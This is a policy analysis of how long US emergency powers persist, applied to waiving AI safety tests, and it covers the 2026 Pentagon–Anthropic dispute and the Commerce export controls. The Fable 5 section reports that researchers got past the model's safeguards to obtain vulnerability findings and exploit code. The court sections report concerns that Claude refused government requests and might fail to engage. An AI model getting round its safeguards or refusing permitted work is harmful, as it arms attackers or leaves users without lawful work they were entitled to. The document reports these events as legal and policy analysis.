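The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared by June 24, 2026. On that date 51 were in force, excluding two orders with no listed renewal. Trump declared another in August to protect the electric grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). If he renewed the others on schedule, 52 are in force in late 2026, with a median age of about eight years.

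The number of national emergencies in effect has grown quickly. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly to end just four old emergencies, the earliest from 1933. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) cites a Congressional Research Service count of 30 in February 2019. There were about 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025, and he declared 11 more in the next twelve and a half months.

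Looking only at emergencies still in force exaggerates how long emergencies last. Of the 42 that presidents declared before 2007, 29 had ended by June 2026. By the dates on the Brennan Center's list, the median length of the 42 was about eleven years.

Some of those 29 emergencies ended because the problem they addressed did. President George H. W. Bush ended the emergency over South Africa in 1991, as the country was dismantling apartheid. Others ended only in name. In 1994 President Clinton replaced an emergency over chemical and biological weapons with a broader one that also covered nuclear weapons and is still in force.

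Most of these emergencies are also narrow. More than half concern a particular foreign country or region, such as Belarus, Mali or Yemen, and their main use is to freeze the property of named people. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) found that 37 of the 40 emergencies then in force cited IEEPA, the sanctions law. Even the 1979 Iran emergency now has little effect. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by FAS (2019) describes it as largely a legal basis for settling questions of ownership. Forty-seven years of renewals are therefore poor evidence that a president would keep waiving AI safety tests, which restrict American companies at home.

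A few declarations have lasted longer than the measures they were meant to support. On March 24, 2026, Trump renewed the emergency behind his worldwide tariffs, a month after the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down and he ended them.

A declared emergency that goes unused can still be useful to a president later. In 2015 President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks, and he and his successors have amended it five times, once through Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump's new emergency over the grid could be used in the same way. If it were still in force when the 72-hour case began, the president would not have to declare another emergency, though he would have to name any further statutory powers he wanted.

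### Why presidents keep renewing them

A president renews an emergency by publishing a notice, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. The notice can be very short. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump gave his reasons in one sentence, saying that relations with Iran were not yet normal and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981.

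One notice can also cover several emergencies. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) lists five declarations about the border, cartels and drugs that Trump renewed together in January. In 2018 the White House was two months late in renewing a second Iran emergency, from 1995, so the emergency technically lapsed before the president published the usual notice.

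Letting a sanctions emergency end has visible drawbacks. Frozen property may go back to its owners, and opponents can accuse the president of rewarding a hostile government. Congress doesn't have to vote on a renewal, and if it votes to end the emergency, it can rarely override the president's veto.

Julie Myers Wood worked at the Treasury soon after President George W. Bush declared emergencies over the September 11 attacks. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes her explanation that the Treasury's powers lasted because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She wrote that nobody had decided the powers should be permanent. Presidents have since used them for purposes nobody had in mind in 2001, such as fighting the fentanyl trade.

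Presidents let some emergencies lapse once nobody needs them. Obama did not renew the emergency he declared over swine flu in 2009. Trump declared one over the electric grid in May 2020, Biden suspended it for 90 days in January 2021, and it apparently lapsed because nobody renewed it. Renewal is nearly automatic for sanctions emergencies because officials use the sanctions every day, but much less so for emergencies over a crisis with a clear end, such as an epidemic or a blackout.

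The most important powers after 2001 came from Congress rather than from emergency declarations. Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that the extraordinary powers of September 2001 have become ordinary. But he adds that Bush went to Congress for his most dramatic and lasting measures, including two wars and wider surveillance. A count of emergency declarations would miss these measures.

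### Democracies under a state of emergency

A state of emergency abroad usually restricts the public far more than an American sanctions order does. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) tested whether such emergencies damage democracy, using data on declines in the democratic features of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

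This is a relative increase. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise start to erode in a given year, for example, the figure would rise to 7 in 100, and the other 93 would not start to erode. The estimate is also less firm than it looks. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 59% using the same number of countries and the same years, so the result evidently depends a good deal on how the test is set up.

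The harder problem is reverse causation. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency, so democratic decline may cause the emergency. A coup attempt or an insurgency could also cause both. Lührmann and Rooney accepted this possibility in the first version of their paper, comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but can also make the patient worse.

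In Turkey, it is hard to separate the effects of emergency rule from the democratic decline that preceded it. President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and renewed it seven times. Turkish democracy had been declining for years before the coup attempt, but the government also used the emergency to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees by decree. Almost immediately after the emergency ended in July 2018, parliament passed a law that kept several emergency powers for another three years.

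Hungary raises the same difficulty. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from a Swedish institute that rates democracies, warned in 2020 that Hungary's parliament had let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. His government gave up those powers that June but took up similar ones in the autumn. In May 2022, a week before the pandemic emergency ended, it declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. But Hungarian democracy had already been weakening long before the pandemic.

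The Israel Democracy Institute studied how emergencies contributed to five stable democracies becoming more autocratic. It identified three routes: formal emergency powers, other extraordinary powers that worked similarly, and talk of emergency that made drastic measures seem necessary. Because the study covered only countries that had declined, it cannot show how often emergencies do no lasting harm. It is more useful as a warning that searching only for formal declarations will miss some of the powers that matter.

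About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions, which vary in who can declare an emergency and what the executive gains from it. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries after natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

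Reverse causation is less of a worry here, because a constitution is normally older than the earthquake or flood. But countries that give their executives strong emergency powers may also have worse hospitals or weaker courts, and the study cannot control for every such difference. If the result holds, rules made in advance affect what governments do in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with Schmitt's view.

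None of these studies directly measures how long a particular power lasts. A country can make emergency powers permanent and remain a democracy, so its democracy rating may barely move. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. Just before it ended in 2017, parliament put milder versions of several powers into ordinary law, including house searches and limits on suspects' movements. Those provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. A waiver of AI safety tests could likewise be extended and then made permanent, with almost no effect on a country's democracy rating.

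### Public spending after a crisis

Higgs objected that economists tested his thesis mostly on spending, but spending has the advantage that governments have recorded it for centuries. *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), by the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, had already shown a similar pattern, in which spending jumped in each world war and then settled well above its prewar level. Peacock and Wiseman thought that wars made people accept taxes they would have resisted in peacetime, and that governments afterwards found new uses for the money.

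Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested the idea more formally in *War Making and State Making* (1985). They applied a statistical method that separates temporary jumps from permanent ones to long series of spending and taxes for Britain, France, Japan and the United States. The largest wars between great powers generally left permanent increases, while smaller wars tended to have only temporary effects. If that is right, Higgs described what happens after rare and enormous crises, and the same may not happen after an emergency much smaller than a world war, such as a blackout in several states.

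The pandemic is a more recent test. It plausibly left US federal spending higher than it would otherwise have been, but by well under two percentage points of GDP. Spending was about 21% of GDP in 2019, rose to about 31% in 2020, and had fallen to about 23% by 2024. In January 2020, before the pandemic affected the budget, the Congressional Budget Office had already projected a rise to more than 23% by 2030, mainly because of an aging population and growing interest payments. Spending reached about that level six years early, partly because interest rates were higher.

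### National defense and the power plants

The Defense Production Act is a better guide to legal powers. When Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, "national defense" roughly meant the armed forces, atomic weapons and military aid to allies. Later Congresses gave the president powers over energy supplies in the 1970s and expanded the definition to include disaster preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

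This is a ratchet in what the act covers, but not in all the powers it gives a president. Congress let the powers to requisition property and control wages expire in 1953. Not every addition followed a crisis. The 2003 change reflected the September 11 attacks, but 1994 was a quiet year. Congress hasn't reversed any of the additions, and presidents have used the wider coverage. In April 2026 Trump signed five determinations under the act's subsidy provisions as part of his energy emergency, though energy had no obvious place in the 1950 definition.

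Emergency powers became persistent much faster in the case of the Department of Energy's orders to keep old power plants open. The orders rely on a 1935 emergency clause in the Federal Power Act. The department had mostly used the clause for short periods, such as during a heat wave or in the days after a hurricane, and usually at the request of a utility or grid operator. In April 2025, Trump told the department to use it to keep plants from closing.

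The department issued the first such order on May 23, 2025, for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Neither the owner nor the regional grid operator had asked for it. A week later it did the same for two oil and gas units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, and by the end of the year it had issued orders for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado.

In 2015, Congress limited orders of this kind to 90 days if they may conflict with environmental law, but the department issued a new one each time. Campbell was still running when a federal appeals court ruled against the department in September 2026. Keeping it running that long would have taken at least six consecutive orders. The 90-day limit suits an emergency that will pass, but the department relied on a risk of future shortages, which had no natural end.

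A president could extend an AI waiver in much the same way. The blackout would end within weeks, but the president could cite the continuing risk of another attack in each new waiver.

### Two powers that lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The government used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, a practice Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 by leaking classified documents. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 but kept the rest of the section.

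Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired on March 15, 2020. The House had voted to renew it, and in May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16, with added privacy protections. Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, then threatened a veto. House leaders lost support from both parties and withdrew the bill. The law went back to its narrower form from before 2001.

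Section 215 lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president all had to agree to keep it, and they disagreed about the terms. No judge ended it, and the threat of terrorism had not disappeared. The power was also easier to give up than it had once been. The National Security Agency had already stopped collecting phone records under the 2015 version of the program, which had produced very little, and the FBI had other ways to get many business records.

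Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results, lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required these reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. The 2015 cyber emergency that the order had amended stayed in force, and Trump renewed it in March 2026.

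The revocation is good evidence against a simple control ratchet, in which the government never gives up authority over AI companies. But it is not reassuring about safety checks, because the power Trump gave up was one of them.

The 2019 emergency at the southern border ended in a similar way. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney had warned that the declaration could enable democratic decline. Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back. When the parties disagree about an emergency power, it may end and return as the presidency changes hands.

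### Why some powers outlast others

| Power | Who has to act to keep it | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 Iran emergency | The president, once a year | 47 years so far |
| Defense Production Act | Congress, at each expiry date | 76 years so far, with some gaps |
| Campbell power plant orders | The Department of Energy, every 90 days | About 16 months up to the court's ruling |
| Section 215 | Congress and the president, every few years | 18 years |
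| Biden's AI reporting requirement | Nobody, but any president could revoke it | Under 15 months |

Part of the difference depends on who renews the power. Officials who can extend the powers they use nearly always do so, as with the Iran emergency and the power plants. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress must vote to renew the Defense Production Act, which has lasted longest.

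How long a power lasts also depends on who gains from it and who objects. The Pentagon and its suppliers rely on the Defense Production Act, and few people strongly oppose it. Section 215 had opponents on the left and the right, and eventually in the White House. Biden's reporting requirement burdened rich companies, and the people it was meant to protect were mostly unaware of it.

A waiver of AI safety tests looks more like the powers that last. Developers could release their models sooner and agencies could use them sooner, while the added risk of accidents would be spread across people who mostly would not know about it. One bad accident could change this quickly, much as Snowden's leak did for section 215. Without one, the comparison suggests that a waiver that officials could renew themselves would outlast the blackout.

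### What sunset clauses achieved

Congress put a sunset clause on 16 sections of the Patriot Act in 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two were section 215 and a power to follow a suspect from phone to phone, and both lapsed in 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed.

British experience also varies. After bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people in November 1974, Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act within about a week. The act was supposed to be temporary, and ministers had to ask for renewal every six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law replaced it. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020, however, expired on schedule in March 2022. The government no longer wanted them by then, so the expiry clause mainly meant that it didn't have to repeal them.

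Sunset clauses have been more successful at changing powers than at ending them. In 2015, section 215 was about to expire, and senators who wanted to keep it unchanged did not have the votes, so they had to accept a bill that ended bulk collection. If the section had been permanent, they could have blocked reform by doing nothing. Deadlines can also lead to broader powers. Congress widened the definition of national defense in 2003 and 2009 in the bills that renewed the Defense Production Act.

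For an AI testing law, much would depend on who can renew a waiver. If the president could extend a 14-day waiver by signing another, renewals would probably follow the pattern of the Campbell orders, though each would at least be a new decision that someone could challenge. If the waiver ended unless both houses voted to keep it, opponents could bring testing back by blocking an extension in either house. Congress might still vote for an extension while people were frightened.

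The law would also have to cover models that utilities were already using. When section 215 expired, the FBI could keep using it for investigations begun before the deadline. If an AI waiver ended on the same terms, utilities could keep running an untested model in the grid, even though every later model would have to pass its evaluation.

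## The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's use restrictions in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the US military could use its AI model, Claude. The dispute was over the company's terms of use, not the waiver of a safety test. No law required Claude to pass a test before the military used it, though the Pentagon's own practice was to test each new version before deploying it. The dispute is relevant here because it shows what the government may do when a developer refuses, whereas the 72-hour case assumes a willing one.

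### What each side wanted

Anthropic had supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks that followed but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

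Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a supplier decide how the military could use AI. According to the Associated Press, it maintained that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it wanted the law to be the only limit. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, an officer might have to wait for a company's permission in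 the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military cannot rely on a critical tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The limit on autonomous warfare resembles a release gate, because Anthropic justified it by saying that Claude was not ready. But the contract apparently included no test that Claude could pass to lift the limit.

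### From the ultimatum to the removal order

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

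Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman repeated the threat to end the partnership and apply the label but did not mention the Defense Production Act.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

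On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes. For one, he found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, which allowed him to act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

A six-month removal period is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. The Pentagon could answer that it had to stop relying on Claude quickly but could not remove it immediately from systems in use. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael's conduct is harder to explain. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote,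 "I think we are very close here."

### The rulings and the 180 days

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one against each designation. On March 26, District Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies, but not on defense contracts.

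| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the February 27 announcements | Days after the March 5 removal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin suspends the wider ban | March 26 | 27 | 21 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | April 8 | 40 | 34 |
| Lin gives her final ruling, for Anthropic | August 27 | 181 | 175 |
| Removal period ends | September 1 | 186 | 180 |
| D.C. Circuit gives its ruling, for the Pentagon | September 25 | 210 | 204 |

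Lin's final ruling came five days before the removal period ended, and the D.C. Circuit's came 24 days after. The appeals court had agreed to expedite the case and heard argument on May 19, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But even a September ruling for Anthropic would have come after the Pentagon was due to finish removing Claude. The interim orders therefore mattered more than the final ones, and the interim order on military use went against Anthropic.

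### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth's two designations rested on similar procurement laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do to a system or product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
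| Which court ruled | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert attacks, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but dropped the claim after the company showed it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

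Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the D.C. Circuit that a person can "manipulate" a product without a hostile motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes what the product does. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

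According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The majority also accepted that a complete break was reasonable, because checking Claude's uses one system at a time would have been slow and uncertain.

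The evidence in California makes this worry look weaker, though not baseless. Lin found that in one such case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the military version, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The company could train a future version to refuse, but the Pentagon would test that version before using it. Testing might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

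Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation, because it comes at the end of a list of hostile acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, that reading might also make a supply chain risk of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

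Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better, but the majority can fairly reply that Congress chose "any person" where the other statute uses "an adversary". Under the majority's reading, a developer that trained a model to refuse control of a power station until someone had tested the model there would also be manipulating the product, which is an awkward consequence for AI safety.

### The constitutional disagreement

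The wording of the statutes explains only part of the split, because the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Both courts relied on the fact that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic had spoken out. Lin thought this showed that the publicity had offended officials more than the terms had, while the D.C. Circuit thought it showed that officials did not mind the publicity.

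Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about urgency. Lin held that the government had shown no emergency and so had to hear Anthropic before acting. The D.C. Circuit held that a hearing afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. It was also more willing to defer to the executive. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

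One of Anthropic's claims failed in California too. Citing *Youngstown*, the company argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that Anthropic had not shown this, so she relied on other grounds to block the agencies from carrying out the order.

The government had also asked Lin to leave the designation in force while it corrected its errors. She refused because the government had not shown that lifting the designation would do any harm. She contrasted this with a 2012 case in which an appeals court left a flawed environmental decision in place, partly because overturning it could have caused regional blackouts. In the 72-hour case, the government could truthfully make the blackout argument, so a judge who found the waiver illegal might still leave the waiver in force.

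### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

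The court does not seem to have ruled by late November. The two sides had apparently not settled either, since Michael said on television on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Axios expected the government to appeal in the California case (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but the National Law Review reported no further action in that case after Lin made her injunction permanent.

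### The case on the four measures

The government can punish an AI developer much faster than it can make one cooperate. Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic about three days, the same as the 72-hour mark, and he and Trump announced the punishment on the third day. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon still did not have the version of Claude without restrictions that it wanted.

Nobody declared an emergency for this purpose. Trump's post cited no statute, and the government later conceded that none supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Michael wrote his four-page memo on the first business day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the designations a day later. Posner and Vermeule would expect an executive to find a statute this easily, but the statutes the government found authorized much less than the posts had claimed.

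Congress did very little to resist. Hegseth notified its committees, and they apparently asked for no further information. Anthropic took ten days to sue, and Lin ruled 17 days later. The company plainly had standing because it was the target of the punishment. The litigation greatly narrowed the measure outside the Pentagon but did not stop the exclusion from defense work. Other agencies could use Claude again, and contractors could use it in their private business.

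The surviving designation was still in force in late November. Michael based it on Anthropic's terms of service rather than on any particular operation, so the end of a war would not remove the reason for it. He also said those terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits in the court record.

### The unused threat and the other suppliers

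The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but apparently never did. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that no government had used the act to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a lawsuit if neither side gave way. Officials may have dropped the idea because their lawyers doubted it would survive in court, which would support Huq's and Mortenson's view that law restrains the executive before any judge is involved. But officials may equally have meant the threat only as a bargaining tactic, or decided that they did not need Claude enough to carry it out. It is unclear from the public record which explanation is correct.

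A threat can become evidence against the government in court even if the government never carries it out. An order under the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, but days after the threat, Hegseth called the company a danger to national security. Lin cited this contradiction as a sign that the official reason was not the real one.

The split between the courts shows the advantage of using two statutes at once. Hegseth lost under one but kept the military exclusion under the other, without having to start again as Trump did after the tariff ruling. In June the government also imposed export controls on the same company, under another set of powers. A president waiving an AI safety test could cite several laws on the first day, and his opponents would have to win against him on each one, perhaps in different courts.

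OpenAI's deal meant the Pentagon lost less when Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and by February Anthropic was the only one of its peers still not supplying a new internal military network. It is less clear what OpenAI agreed to. The company and the Pentagon had reportedly settled on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though as a competitor he had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, one company's safety limit is a weak check on the government if other companies will supply a similar model without it.

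That changes when no other company has an equally good model. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and fixing software flaws. Within weeks, Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it. Michael, who still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. The model in the 72-hour case has the same strengths, and a president who needed it by day 7 might find it quicker to accept its developer's terms than to fight them.

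## US government control of AI model releases from June 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its AI model. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two of the company's newest models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak. The department imposed this restriction by letter, without a new law from Congress, and lifted it the same way 18 days later.

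### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reports that Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, and technology executives had called Trump before he changed his mind.

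The White House order asks developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of early access. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber skills to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer and officials then choose together which "trusted partners" get it next. The order does not give officials a say in when the public gets the model.

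One sentence provides that nothing in this section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as authority for a license, but the sentence does not forbid them to require one under another law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

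### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it, for defensive work. American and British officials had tested Fable 5 before its release.

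Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check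 its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, the R Street Institute reports.

The public explanations came later and conflict. Sacks said the technique let people use a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. If so, it is hard to see why officials singled out Fable 5, though Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

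On June 26, Lutnick partly relented, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and that Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply the model to the organizations on an attached list. The letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and customers began to regain access the next day.

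### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a license for something other companies may still do without one. The department had often sent such letters to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers. It can send one without first publishing a rule and taking comments.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

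Both grounds are open to challenge, for three reasons:

- **The controlled item.** Export rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter never identified that item. An earlier rule had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.
- **The export.** A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. The department's own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.
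- **The reach.** The regulation is about the intelligence services of particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

The department's best reply on the second point is that a rival with access to a model might slowly obtain the technology through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the same rules let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the controlled source code from it.

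Lawyers still disagreed about how weak the case was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought that individual answers from a model might count as technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. But he wrote this on June 15, the day before the letter became public, and Lutnick had restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

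The procedure was also unusual. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). His claim about the law is doubtful for the first legal ground, because the statute covers technologies that an interagency process has identified. He would be right only if an earlier review had already covered models of this kind.

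### Who objected

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". It did not sue, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Suing might not have restored the models any sooner, since the export controls lasted only 18 days, and in the Pentagon dispute the first court order in Anthropic's favor came 27 days after the announcements.

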